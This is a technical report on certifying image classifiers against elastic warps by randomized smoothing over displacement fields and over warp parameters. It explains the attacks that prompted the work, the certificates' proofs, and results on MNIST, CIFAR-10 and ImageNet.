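# Certified robustness to elastic image warps by smoothing over displacement fields and warp parameters

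## Displacement fields, elastic warps and randomized smoothing

An elastic warp deforms an image by moving each pixel a short distance, with neighbouring pixels moving by nearly the same amount, as if the image were printed on a rubber sheet and someone pulled at it. A person usually still sees the same object, but since 2018 researchers have known how to find, for almost any image, a warp of about a pixel that changes a neural network's classification.

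A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter a network's answer on a given image. The first certificates covered small changes to pixel values. For large networks, the method that worked was randomized smoothing, which replaces the network's answer on one image with its average answer on many randomly disturbed copies. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to warps by disturbing the positions of the pixels instead of their colours. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2021) bounded the effect of smooth warps without random noise. Both papers describe a warp as a field of small arrows, one for each pixel.

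### Images, warps and interpolation

A digital image is a table of brightness values, one for each position p = (x, y) on a grid (a colour image has three such tables). A displacement field v, also called a vector field, gives each position a two-dimensional shift v(p). The warp is the map

T(p) = p + v(p),

and the warped image has at p the value that the original has at T(p). Each arrow therefore runs from a pixel of the new image to the place in the old image that supplies its colour. A field of arrows pointing right moves the picture left.

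T(p) seldom lands exactly on a grid point, so the software has to interpolate between pixels. Alfarra et al. and Ruoss et al. both use bilinear interpolation, which takes a weighted mean of the four surrounding pixels. A pixel at horizontal distance Δx and vertical distance Δy from T(p) gets the weight (1 − Δx)(1 − Δy). For example, if the four pixels have brightness 0.2 (top left), 0.6 (top right), 0.4 (bottom left) and 1.0 (bottom right), and T(p) falls a quarter of the way across and halfway down, the two left pixels get weight 0.375 each and the two right pixels 0.125 each. The new value is 0.075 + 0.075 + 0.15 + 0.125 = 0.425.

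This kind of averaging loses detail, so applying two warps in succession does not generally give the same result as applying one combined warp. For example, a half-pixel shift turns black and white stripes one pixel wide a uniform grey, and a second shift cannot restore them.

### Rigid, affine and elastic warps

Rigid warps move the picture as a whole and leave its shape alone. A translation has the same v(p) everywhere. A rotation by an angle θ about the centre has

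v(x, y) = (x(cos θ − 1) − y sin θ, x sin θ + y(cos θ − 1)),

which is zero at the centre and grows with the distance from it. Ten degrees of rotation on an image 224 pixels wide shift the corners by about 28 pixels.

Affine warps include these and add stretching and shearing. Their displacement is v(x, y) = (ax + by + e, cx + dy + f), so six numbers fix the whole field, and parallel lines stay parallel. An elastic warp can also bend lines, and it can stretch one corner of the image while shrinking another. A general field on an N × M image has 2NM free parameters, or 2,048 for a 32 × 32 image. Smooth fields can be described with fewer parameters. Alfarra and colleagues build them from a few low-frequency cosine waves, and medical imaging often uses a coarse lattice of control points with a spline between them.

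If neighbouring displacements differ too much, the warp folds the image over itself. Along a single line this is easy to see. Pixels at positions 3 and 4 with displacements 0.8 and −0.4 read from positions 3.8 and 3.6, so they have swapped order. In two dimensions the test is the Jacobian determinant of T, the factor by which the warp scales a tiny area around p. With v₁ and v₂ for the two components of the field, it is

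J = (1 + ∂v₁/∂x)(1 + ∂v₂/∂y) − (∂v₁/∂y)(∂v₂/∂x).

Small patches keep their orientation where J is positive, collapse where J is zero, and appear mirrored where J is negative.

Checking J only at the grid points can miss folds. In *Certified Folding-Free Deformable Image Registration*, a paper on aligning brain scans, Zhao, Zhou and Liao (2026) give a two-dimensional example in which one grid point moves by 1.5 grid spacings and overtakes its neighbour. Two cells of the interpolated map fold, but the usual finite-difference estimate of J stays at 0.25 or above at every grid point, because the estimate at a point uses the point's neighbours but not the point itself. They also applied an exact test over whole cells to the output of ANTs SyN, a widely used alignment program. In every map, they found folded cells that the grid-point check had missed, with a median of ten per map.

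Folds are not a serious problem for classification, which does not require inverting the warp. However, a guarantee that limits only the size of the field covers folded images as well as elastic ones, so it is a stronger requirement on the classifier than robustness to elastic warps alone.

### The attacks that prompted the certificates

Two papers from 2018 showed that networks are vulnerable to such fields. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) searches for a field by minimising an objective with two terms. The first term falls as the network's score for a chosen wrong class catches up with its scores for the other classes. The second adds up the differences between the displacements of adjacent pixels, which penalises jagged fields more than smooth ones. The bilinear formula makes it possible to compute how the warped image responds to each arrow,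 so a standard gradient-based solver (L-BFGS) can minimise the objective. On MNIST, which contains handwritten digits at 28 × 28 pixels, the attack succeeded on 99.95% to 100% of images across three networks. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, it succeeded on 98.84% of images for one network and 99.56% for another.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether people notice the warps. They showed 93 online participants an original photograph and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. Participants chose the warped version in 47.01% of trials, where 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

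*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) searches more directly for a displacement field. It approximates the gap between the network's scores for the correct label and a rival label as a linear function of the field, then solves for the smallest field, in the least-squares sense, that would close the gap. It smooths this field with a Gaussian filter, warps the image, and repeats the process until the label changes, typically after four to seven rounds. The effect of moving a pixel is the network's sensitivity to that pixel's value multiplied by the image gradient there, so flat areas get almost no displacement and most of it is concentrated along edges.

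Alaifari and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it changed the label and moved no pixel by more than three pixels. ADef succeeded on 98.94% to 99.85% of correctly classified images across two MNIST networks and two large networks for ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories). In successful attacks, the largest shift averaged about 1.2 and 1.1 pixels on the two MNIST networks and just under 0.6 on ImageNet. Making the fields smoother, by widening the filter from one pixel to eight, lowered the success rate against one of the ImageNet networks from 98.94% to 67.54%. Some of that drop comes from the three-pixel limit, which Alaifari and colleagues consider strict for very smooth fields.

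Defences against pixel changes do not reliably protect against warps. The standard defence, adversarial training, shows the network attacked images during training. Xiao and colleagues' warps fooled networks trained this way on pixel attacks in 28% to 50% of cases, while two pixel-value attacks stayed at or below 9% on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. The comparison slightly favours the warps, because the pixel changes had a fixed size limit and the warps had none. Alaifari and colleagues found a weaker effect, with ADef fooling two MNIST networks adversarially trained on pixel attacks only 6.67% and 20.35% of the time.

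*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (Rowe, Thérien et al., 2022) reports an attack on pixel-robust networks that used only a grid of 300 combinations of rotation and translation. Accuracy fell from above 99% to about 0.6% on MNIST, and from about 85% to between 15% and 19% on CIFAR-10, which is lower than the 26% that an ordinary network kept under the same attack. ADef had failed against different networks, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But a failed attack is weak evidence that a network is safe, because a better search may succeed, and this is the argument for certificates.

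The attacks predate current networks and defences, but the technique has found other uses. *AutoFFS* (Friedrich, Bieder and colleagues, 2026) uses adversarial elastic deformation to help plan facial feminization surgery. It trains networks to classify skulls in magnetic resonance scans as male or female, then optimises a warp of a patient's skull until the classification changes for six of these networks. A lattice of 32 control points along each axis defines the displacement field, and penalties on its first and second derivatives keep it smooth. The warps also changed the classification for two networks not used in the optimisation, on every skull in the test set. Optimising against only the single best network reduced this to about 71% of skulls.

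### Measuring the size of a warp

The measure of size used to certify against pixel noise works poorly for warps. If a white stroke on a black background moves by one pixel, pixels along its edge jump from black to white, the largest change possible, though the picture looks the same. The largest pixel change in ADef's successful warps averaged 0.75 on MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and about 0.2 on ImageNet. Pixel attacks in the literature usually limit changes to between 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST and to 2/255 (less than 0.01) on ImageNet, so a certificate at those levels does not cover even a barely visible warp.

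The alternative is to measure the field. Alaifari and colleagues take the largest shift of any pixel,

max over p of ‖v(p)‖₂,

where ‖v(p)‖₂ is the ordinary length of the arrow at p. Alfarra and colleagues, when they certify arbitrary fields, use the ℓ2 norm of the whole field, the square root of the sum of all the squared arrow lengths. These behave very differently. A translation of a 32 × 32 image by two pixels has a largest shift of 2, whatever the size of the image. Its ℓ2 norm is 2√(32 × 32) = 64. (Alfarra and colleagues print √(2NM) for this case, which would be about 45 and belongs to a shift of √2 pixels; their point, that the norm grows with the image, is unaffected.) A field that moves one pixel by two and leaves the others alone has size 2 in both measures. So a limit on the ℓ2 norm leaves room for violent local changes and almost none for a gentle movement of the whole picture.

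Neither measure captures visual similarity. In a blank region, the arrows can point anywhere without changing the image, so two fields of quite different size may produce identical pictures. The largest shift also doesn't measure whether neighbouring pixels move together. Ruoss and colleagues illustrate that if each pixel moves independently by up to one grid length, the result can look pixelated and unnatural. They therefore add a flow constraint, which limits how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ.

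Alfarra and colleagues rescale every image's coordinates to run from −1 to 1 in both directions. A shift of r in these units is r/2 times the image width in pixels, so a shift of 0.1 is 1.6 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 11.2 pixels on an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave randomized smoothing its standard form. Given any base classifier f and an input z, the smoothed classifier adds random noise ε to many copies of z, runs f on each, and returns the most frequent class. Alfarra and colleagues average f's scores for each class instead of counting votes, but the guarantee has the same form. Let pA be the probability (or average score) of the leading class under the noise and pB that of the runner-up.

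For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer for every change δ to the input with

‖δ‖₂ < R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The certified radius R grows with the noise level and with the top class's lead.

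A change δ to the input shifts the centre of the distribution of noisy copies. The proof for two classes assumes only that f assigns class A to a share pA of the original distribution, so it must cover the f whose share of class A would fall the most after the shift. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, shows that this worst-case f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of class A after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is the formula above with pB = 1 − pA. Since such an f exists, nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone, though the true safe distance for a real network may well be longer.

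Uniform noise gives a simpler rule. If each coordinate of the noise is uniform between −λ and λ, the answer holds for every change with

‖δ‖₁ ≤ λ(pA − pB),

where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The noisy copies now fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. Moving the cube by δ uncovers at most a fraction ‖δ‖₁/(2λ) of its volume, so class A can lose at most that much probability and its rival can gain at most as much. Class A stays ahead until the two effects together use up its lead. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, state the radius as 2λ(pA − 1/2), which is the same thing when pB = 1 − pA. The radius can never exceed λ, whereas the Gaussian one has no such ceiling in theory.

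Cohen and colleagues assume nothing about f, so their method can be extended to warps. With the image held fixed, warping it with a displacement field and then classifying the result is a function of the field. The input z is now the displacement field, or the few numbers that generate it, and the same two formulas bound how far z can change without changing the smoothed classifier's prediction. Alfarra and colleagues add noise either to every pixel's displacement, which they call DeformRS-VF, or to the generating numbers, which they call DeformRS-Par. This report calls the two versions full-field smoothing and parameter smoothing. The guarantee concerns warps of the original image. An image that is already warped when it reaches the classifier is a different case, because the noise then warps it a second time.

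Suppose that under noise with σ = 0.1 on the two numbers of a translation the leading class has pA = 0.9 and the runner-up has pB = 0.1. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.282 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.282, so

R = 0.05 × 2.563 = 0.128.

On a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.128 covers translations of up to about two pixels in any direction. With full-field smoothing, a radius of 0.128 would limit the norm of the entire displacement field, so it would cover only far smaller warps.

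Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class. They then draw 100,000 fresh copies, count how often that class appears, and compute a lower bound on pA that holds with at least 99.9% confidence. They set pB to one minus this bound. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA), with the bound in place of pA. Otherwise, it abstains. Alfarra and colleagues use the same sample sizes and confidence level.

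In the example, 90,000 votes out of 100,000 give a lower bound of about 0.897 and a radius of 0.126, so sampling reduces the radius only slightly. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius would be about 0.11. Sampling reduces the radius more when the votes are nearly unanimous. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the bound stays just below 1 and the radius is limited to about 3.8σ, or about six pixels of translation on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1. The procedure is also slow. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on a single graphics card for one ImageNet picture.

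To compare classifiers, researchers report certified accuracy at a radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is clean accuracy (accuracy on undisturbed test images), apart from abstentions. The classifier's true robust accuracy at radius r is at least its certified accuracy and at most its accuracy under the best known attack.

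More noise allows certification at larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. With Gaussian noise on ImageNet pixel values, Cohen and colleagues reached 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25 and could certify 49% of images at radius 0.5. At σ = 1.00 they could still certify 12% at radius 3.0, but clean accuracy fell to 44%. Yang and colleagues point out that with enough noise, the smoothed classifier gives nearly the same answer to every input, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. For each radius, they report the best result over several noise levels, as Alfarra and colleagues do in their comparisons with earlier methods, so two figures from the same table may belong to different classifiers.

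## The case for certifying every displacement field

An attacker who can warp an image can also choose the warp. A certificate for rotations gives no protection against a ripple, and a certificate for ripples may give none against a small twist in one corner. In 2021, the available methods that worked on ImageNet covered only one kind of transformation at a time. The method of Ruoss and colleagues covered smooth fields in general, but it had to solve an optimisation problem for every image, which restricted it to small networks. Alfarra and colleagues designed full-field smoothing (DeformRS-VF) to cover every displacement field and work with networks of any size.

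They describe the certificate as agnostic to the structure of the warp. It limits only the size of the field, so it covers any small enough warp, including translations, rotations and ripples. It also covers local warps, such as their example of rotating a single patch. Suppose an attacker rotates a patch of 5 × 5 pixels by an angle θ about its centre and leaves the rest of the image alone. A pixel at distance r from the centre moves by 2r sin(θ/2). The squared distances of the 25 pixels from the centre add up to 100, so the ℓ2 norm of the whole field is 20 sin(θ/2) pixels. A certificate with a radius of 2 pixels therefore covers rotations up to about 11 degrees, wherever the patch lies. A certificate for affine warps cannot cover this case at any radius, because no affine field rotates one patch and is zero everywhere else.

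### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

Full-field smoothing treats the positions of the pixels as the input. Let x be the image, p the list of all its grid positions, and I(x, z) the image that results from reading x at a list of positions z, with interpolation where a position falls between grid points. Reading x at the grid positions themselves changes nothing, so I(x, p) = x. The smoothed classifier is

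ĝ(x, p) = E[f(I(x, p + ε))],

where f is the base classifier, which gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and E is the average over the noise ε. The noise has 2NM independent components for an N × M image, one horizontal and one vertical shift for every pixel.

Let pA be the highest average score and pB the second highest. The theorem of Alfarra and colleagues states that ĝ(x, p + ψ) has the same leading class as ĝ(x, p) for every displacement field ψ with

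‖ψ‖₁ ≤ λ(pA − pB), if each component of the noise is uniform between −λ and λ, or

‖ψ‖₂ ≤ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), if each component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ.

These formulas are the same as those for pixel noise, except that a displacement field replaces the change in brightness. The quantity ĝ(x, p + ψ) is an average over copies of the original image, each warped once by the sum of ψ and the noise.

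### Why the guarantee holds

The proof first holds the image x fixed. For a given class, let h(z) be the score that f gives this class on the warped image I(x, z). Then h takes 2NM numbers and returns one number between 0 and 1. It may be very erratic, because a tiny shift of a few pixels can move the warped image across a decision boundary of the network and make h jump.

Averaging the score h over the noise removes its jumps. Let s(ψ) = E[h(p + ψ + ε)] be the average score when the noise is centred on the field ψ. Two nearby centres produce almost the same distribution of random fields, so their average scores are close, however erratic h is. The Lipschitz property makes this precise. A function is c-Lipschitz if moving its input by a distance t changes its output by at most ct.

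The shifted-cube argument for uniform pixel noise also applies to uniform noise on the 2NM displacement coordinates. Moving the cube's centre by ψ uncovers at most a fraction ‖ψ‖₁/(2λ) of the cube. Since h lies between 0 and 1, the average score is 1/(2λ)-Lipschitz in the ℓ1 norm. Levine and Feizi (2021) state the result in this form in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* and credit it to earlier work by Lee and colleagues.

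The Gaussian case takes more work, and here Alfarra and colleagues adapt an argument from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. When the centre of the noise moves in a direction u of unit length, the average score changes at the rate

E[h(p + ψ + ε) (ε · u)] / σ².

The formula contains no derivative of h, because the derivative falls on the Gaussian density, so h can have any number of jumps. Among all h with average score s, this rate is largest for the one that gives a score of 1 to the fields with the largest ε · u and 0 to all the others. Any other h with the same average moves some of that score to fields with a smaller ε · u, which lowers the rate. The maximum is φ(Φ⁻¹(s))/σ, where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

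This maximum depends on s. The average score can initially fall by up to about 0.4 per σ of movement when it is 0.5, but only by about 0.027 per σ when it is 0.99. Applying Φ⁻¹ removes this dependence. Its slope at s is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(s)), and multiplying this by the maximum gives 1/σ at every s, so Φ⁻¹ of the average score is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm.

A certificate that ignored this difference would be much weaker. Salman and colleagues also derive a plain Lipschitz bound for the average score itself, with the constant √(2/π)/σ. With pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1 it certifies a radius of 0.50σ, where the transformed version certifies 1.28σ, and even a perfect score would give it no more than 0.63σ. (Their constant is twice as large as it needs to be for scores between 0 and 1. The sharper one would double both of these radii, which still leaves them short.)

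If every class's score is c-Lipschitz, a displacement field of size t can lower the leading score by at most ct and raise any other score by at most ct. If the leading score is ahead by d, the prediction therefore stays the same as long as t is below d/(2c). For uniform noise, d is pA − pB and c is 1/(2λ), so the certified radius is λ(pA − pB). For Gaussian noise, d is Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) and c is 1/σ, so the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

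### What the proof leaves out

The proof requires only that the score stay between 0 and 1, so it holds however I(x, z) computes pixel values. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) states the general principle that randomized smoothing certifies expectations of bounded functions, and that an interpolation scheme composed with a neural network is such a function. Alfarra and colleagues use bilinear interpolation in all their experiments, but the theorem would hold unchanged for nearest-pixel or spline interpolation. This is convenient because interpolation blurs the image and makes the warped pixels an awkward function of the displacements, which a method that tracks pixel values through the network has to bound.

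An interpolation scheme that damages the image more will still lower pA and with it the radius. The guarantee also covers only images rendered with the same scheme the smoothed classifier uses. If a lens or uneven glass distorts a scene before the camera records it, the image will differ slightly from any bilinear warp of the undistorted photograph, so the theorem does not strictly apply.

The network can also be replaced, and so can the object that the noise deforms. *3DeformRS* extends the approach to point clouds, the sets of points in space that driverless cars and surgical robots use to represent their surroundings, and certifies against parameterised deformations such as rotation and twisting. Each point has its own coordinates, so moving it requires no interpolation. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) still uses the Gaussian lemma, applying it to encoders, networks that output a list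 of numbers describing an image instead of a class.

Cohen and colleagues proved that pixel smoothing cannot certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone, but this result may not carry over to displacement fields. The proof relies on a worst-case classifier with a flat decision boundary. For displacement fields, that classifier would have to distinguish any two fields on opposite sides of the boundary. However, f receives only the warped image, and fields that differ only where the picture is blank can produce identical images. There may therefore be no network that can realise the worst case, and the true safe radius could be larger than the formula gives even for the least favourable network. The certified radius of a full-field certificate is thus not necessarily the point where the classifier fails.

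### Running the certificate

The program estimates pA by sampling, as it does for pixel noise. For each sample of a CIFAR-10 image, it adds 2,048 independent Gaussian numbers to the grid positions, resamples the image and runs the network. Alfarra and colleagues' smallest noise level, σ = 0.1 in their rescaled coordinates, is 1.6 pixels on a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 image and 1.4 pixels on a 28-pixel-wide MNIST image.

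The certification procedure uses the code of Cohen and colleagues, which counts votes instead of averaging scores. The theorem still applies, since a vote is a score of either 0 or 1. The 100,000 samples that bound pA have to be separate from the 100 that pick the candidate class, because if the class was picked partly by luck, reusing those 100 would inflate the estimate. If 99,000 of the 100,000 samples vote for the candidate, the lower confidence bound on pA is about 0.989. Since Φ⁻¹(0.989) ≈ 2.29, the certified radius at σ = 1.6 pixels is about 1.6 × 2.29 ≈ 3.7 pixels.

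Setting pB to one minus the bound on pA avoids a second statistical estimate, but Levine and Feizi point out that it makes certification impossible when pA is at or below one half. Suppose the leading class has 45% of the votes and its nearest rival has 20%. The formula would certify a radius of 0.36σ with the exact probabilities, but the program abstains.

For each image, the program has at most a 0.001 probability of returning a class and radius that do not hold for the smoothed classifier. On a test set of 10,000 images, up to ten certificates could be wrong on average, so Cohen and colleagues call the resulting figure "approximate" certified accuracy. They found the difference from a strict lower bound negligible when the failure probability is this small.

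The ceiling of about 3.8σ on the radius follows from the number of samples. Suppose all n samples vote for the same class. If the true probability of that class were q, this would happen with probability qⁿ. The lower confidence bound is the smallest q that makes a unanimous vote at least as likely as the permitted failure probability α, so qⁿ = α and q = α^(1/n). With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000,

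q = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.999931,

and Φ⁻¹(0.999931) is about 3.81. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ, even for a network that gives the same answer to every conceivable warp. At σ = 0.1 this comes to 6.1 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on MNIST. Buying a higher ceiling with more samples is expensive. A million samples would raise it only to about 4.35σ, a gain of 14% for ten times the computation. In a plot of certified accuracy against radius, the curve slopes down gently and then drops to zero at the ceiling, which can look like a sudden failure of the classifier but only reflects the number of samples.

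Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes less computation. In their pixel-noise experiments, Cohen and colleagues needed only 100 samples and 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image for prediction, although the program then abstained on 12% of images. Because the program relies on sampling, an attacker can also make it abstain often by pushing an image close to the edge of its certified region, where the leading class holds barely more than half of the votes. This does not change the smoothed classifier's true answer.

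### What the noise does to an image

With Gaussian noise of 1.6 pixels on each coordinate, a typical pixel takes its colour from a point about 2 pixels away, in a direction independent of its neighbour's. In about a third of horizontally adjacent pairs, the two pixels take their colours from points in the reverse left-to-right order. The noisy copies are therefore not elastic warps. They look more like a picture seen through frosted glass, and an image only 32 pixels wide loses much of its fine detail.

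The noise fields are also far larger than the fields they protect against. A typical noise field has an ℓ2 norm of σ√(2NM), or about 72 pixels on CIFAR-10, while the largest radius the program can certify at this noise level is 6.1. Cohen and colleagues observed the same imbalance with pixel noise and suggested that the large random disturbance drowns out the small adversarial one.

An ordinary network isn't trained on such pictures, so it can't be expected to classify them correctly. The certificate would still be valid, since the theorem holds for any f, but pA would be low and the radius small or absent. Alfarra and colleagues therefore train each base classifier on images warped with random fields like those used in certification. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they train ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, for 90 epochs (passes through the training images).

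### Results

Alfarra and colleagues report a certified accuracy of about 90% on MNIST and 60% on CIFAR-10 at a field radius of 2 pixels in the ℓ2 norm. The main text has no full-field result for ImageNet, though they certify other kinds of warp on that dataset.

The reported average certified radius, a mean over test images in which a misclassified image counts as zero, is 4.01 pixels on MNIST and 3.73 on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.1. These averages are high relative to the sampling ceilings of 5.3 and 6.1 pixels, which the classifier would reach with unanimous votes on every image. It achieves about three quarters of the ceiling on MNIST and 61% on CIFAR-10, so at this noise level the scrambling does surprisingly little harm to the recognition of digits.

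The weakness is that a radius of 2 or even 6 pixels has to cover the combined movement of every pixel in the image. If all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image move equally far, a field norm of 2 pixels allows each of them to move a sixteenth of a pixel. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that full-field smoothing suffers from the curse of dimensionality and certifies only imperceptible deformations, and they show samples from the certified region that look just like the originals. They regard this as a trade-off between how general a family of warps is and how visible its certified warps can be.

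They reply that imperceptible warps are worth certifying because attackers use them, and they cite ADef, the attack by Alaifari and colleagues. This is a sound reason to want such certificates. ADef's displacement fields don't come from a simple family, so a guarantee for rotations or translations would not apply to them, but the full-field guarantee applies to any that are small enough.

Many of ADef's attack fields are probably too large for the certificate, despite being too small to notice. On MNIST, a field norm of 2 allows only two pixels to move by 1.2 pixels, about the average largest shift in ADef's successful attacks, and the ceiling of 5.3 allows 19. The edges that ADef displaces, here the outline of a handwritten digit, usually run through many more pixels than that, although not all of them move by the maximum. A smoothed classifier may well withstand these attacks, which fooled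 ordinary networks, but full-field smoothing does not prove that it will.

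## The case for certifying a few warp parameters

Many real-world image warps come from simple camera movements, such as tilting the camera, stepping closer or moving to the left, and one or two numbers describe the whole displacement field. Full-field smoothing covers these warps only in principle, because its certified radius is too small to include visible ones. Alfarra and colleagues therefore propose parameter smoothing (DeformRS-Par), which adds noise to the few numbers that generate the field and certifies how far those numbers may change.

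### Noise on the parameters

Let φ be a short vector of parameters and v_φ the displacement field it generates. With x for the image and p for the list of grid positions, as before, the smoothed classifier is

g̃_φ(x, p) = E[f(I(x, p + v_{φ+ε}(p)))].

For each sample, the program draws one random number for a rotation or two for a translation, computes the whole displacement field from them, resamples the image and runs the network on the result. The noisy copies are rotated or shifted pictures, which are much easier to recognise than the scrambled images that full-field smoothing produces.

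The certified radii have the same formulas as in full-field smoothing, in the ℓ1 norm for uniform noise and the ℓ2 norm for Gaussian noise, but they limit the change in φ instead of the displacement field. The proof carries over because it requires only a bounded score, so the rule that turns φ into a field can be nonlinear, as it is for rotation, which uses the sine and cosine of the angle. Alfarra and colleagues present this result as a corollary of their full-field theorem, but one can equally see full-field smoothing as the case in which φ lists every displacement separately.

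The program warps the original image only once, so it can treat all these warps alike. *TSS* (2021), a smoothing method with a different guarantee, needs one technique for "resolvable" transformations such as translation and another for rotation and scaling.

Smoothing over a few warp parameters can certify much larger warps than smoothing over the full displacement field. On CIFAR-10, with noise of σ = 1.6 pixels, the average certified radius for translations is 5.25 pixels. A translation of that length moves every pixel by 5.25, so its norm as a displacement field is 5.25 × 32 = 168 pixels. Full-field smoothing at the same noise level had an average certified radius of 3.73 pixels in the same norm.

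A certificate over warp parameters covers only the chosen family of warps. A guarantee for rotations up to 30 degrees does not cover a one-degree rotation combined with a shift of a single pixel by a hundredth of its width, because no rotation angle produces that displacement field. The case for parameter smoothing therefore depends on which warps one expects. It suits changes that arise in the physical world better than it suits an attacker who can move pixels at will. Alfarra and colleagues give such physical changes as a reason for studying deformations.

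### Rotation, scaling and translation

From here on, x and y again stand for a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, measured from the centre. A translation has two parameters, the components of its constant shift. A rotation has one, the angle θ, which generates the field given earlier. Scaling also has one parameter, α, and the field

v(x, y) = ((α − 1)x, (α − 1)y).

With α = 1.2, each pixel takes its colour from a point 20% further from the centre, so the picture shrinks.

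The noise distribution depends on the range of the parameter. Alfarra and colleagues use uniform noise for rotation angles, which run from −180° to 180°, and for scaling factors, which they restrict to between 0.3 and 1.7. Gaussian noise would occasionally draw a scaling factor below zero, which turns the picture upside down. They use Gaussian noise for translations, because shifts have no natural limit. Its ℓ2 guarantee also suits translations, because it covers the same distance in every direction. Under the ℓ1 guarantee of uniform noise, a radius of 5 pixels would cover a shift of 5 pixels to the right but only about 3.5 pixels along a diagonal.

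Sampling hardly limits the radius of the uniform certificate. If all 100,000 samples agree, the radius is 0.9999λ. On MNIST, with angles drawn from −90° to 90°, the average certified rotation was 85°, close to the maximum of 90°.

For rotations, the formula can greatly underestimate the range of angles over which the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same. Alfarra and colleagues also train networks with λ = 180°, where the noise covers the full circle. Rotating the original image then doesn't change the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't change the smoothed classifier's scores or its answer. With a lead of 0.5, the formula still certifies only 90°, because it treats the angle as a point on a line rather than on a circle.

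The following certified accuracies come from networks trained separately for each kind of warp. Each figure is the best over several noise levels.

| Warp | Parameters | Noise | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 1 | Uniform | 96.85% (30°) | 91.82% (10°) | 39.00% (10°) |
| Scaling | 1 | Uniform | 98.70% (20%) | 90.30% (20%) | 42.80% (15%) |
| Translation | 2 | Gaussian | 99.20% (5 pixels) | 88.80% (5 pixels) | 48.20% (5 pixels) |

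Five pixels are 16% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but only 2% of the width of an ImageNet image, so the ImageNet translation result is weaker than it looks.

### One affine certificate for combined warps

A network trained for rotations has no guarantee when the camera also moves closer. Alfarra and colleagues therefore train a single network against all affine warps, with independent Gaussian noise of the same σ on the six numbers in

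v(x, y) = (ax + by + e, cx + dy + f).

Using the same σ for a and e makes sense only because the coordinates are rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Setting a = 0.1 then moves the left and right edges by 0.1, and setting e = 0.1 moves the whole picture by the same amount. In pixel coordinates, a = 0.1 would move the edges of an ImageNet image by 11 pixels and e = 0.1 would move it by a tenth of a pixel.

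The certificate limits the ℓ2 norm of the six numbers, so we can check whether it covers a particular warp by writing the warp in affine form and computing this norm. The norm of a translation is its length. Scaling by α has norm √2 |α − 1|. A rotation by θ has a = d = cos θ − 1, c = sin θ and b = −sin θ. The squares add up to 4 − 4 cos θ, so the norm is 2√2 sin(θ/2).

On MNIST, about 90% of test images have a certified affine radius of at least 0.3. That covers any translation up to 4.2 pixels, any rotation up to about 12 degrees and any scaling up to about 21%, though not all three at their limits together. On ImageNet, the highest average radius that Alfarra and colleagues plot is only 0.08, equivalent to a rotation of about 3 degrees or a translation of 9 pixels.

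For a combination of warps, one looks for the combination with the largest norm. Take a shear by s, which slides the rows of the image sideways past each other, followed by a rotation by θ. The rotation alone has the values of a, b, c and d given above. The shear adds s cos θ to b and s sin θ to d, while e and f stay at zero. Most of the cross terms cancel in the sum of squares, and the norm is

√(s² − 2s sin θ + 4 − 4 cos θ).

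For shears from 0 to 2% and rotations up to 2 degrees either way, the norm is at most 0.0651, reached at s = 0.02 and θ = −2°. With θ = +2° the two warps partly cancel, and the norm is 0.038. An image is therefore safe against the whole range if its certified radius is at least 0.0651, which is true of 91.28% of CIFAR-10 test images and 43.6% of ImageNet images.

The only earlier result for this combination is from DeepG, a deterministic method by Balunović and colleagues (2019), which certified 54.2% on CIFAR-10. The 37-point gap reflects differences in the networks and their training as well as in the certificates. DeepG bounds the warped pixel values by linear programming and uses no random noise, which restricts it to small networks, whereas Alfarra and colleagues smooth a ResNet-18 that they trained on affine warps. They suggest that methods like DeepG also require too much computation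 to be used in training networks for certification. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* supports this explanation. It describes earlier deterministic verifiers as far too slow for use in training and presents one for graphics processors that is 60 to 42,600 times faster. Alfarra and colleagues also note that DeepG assumes a different threat model, so the comparison is not direct.

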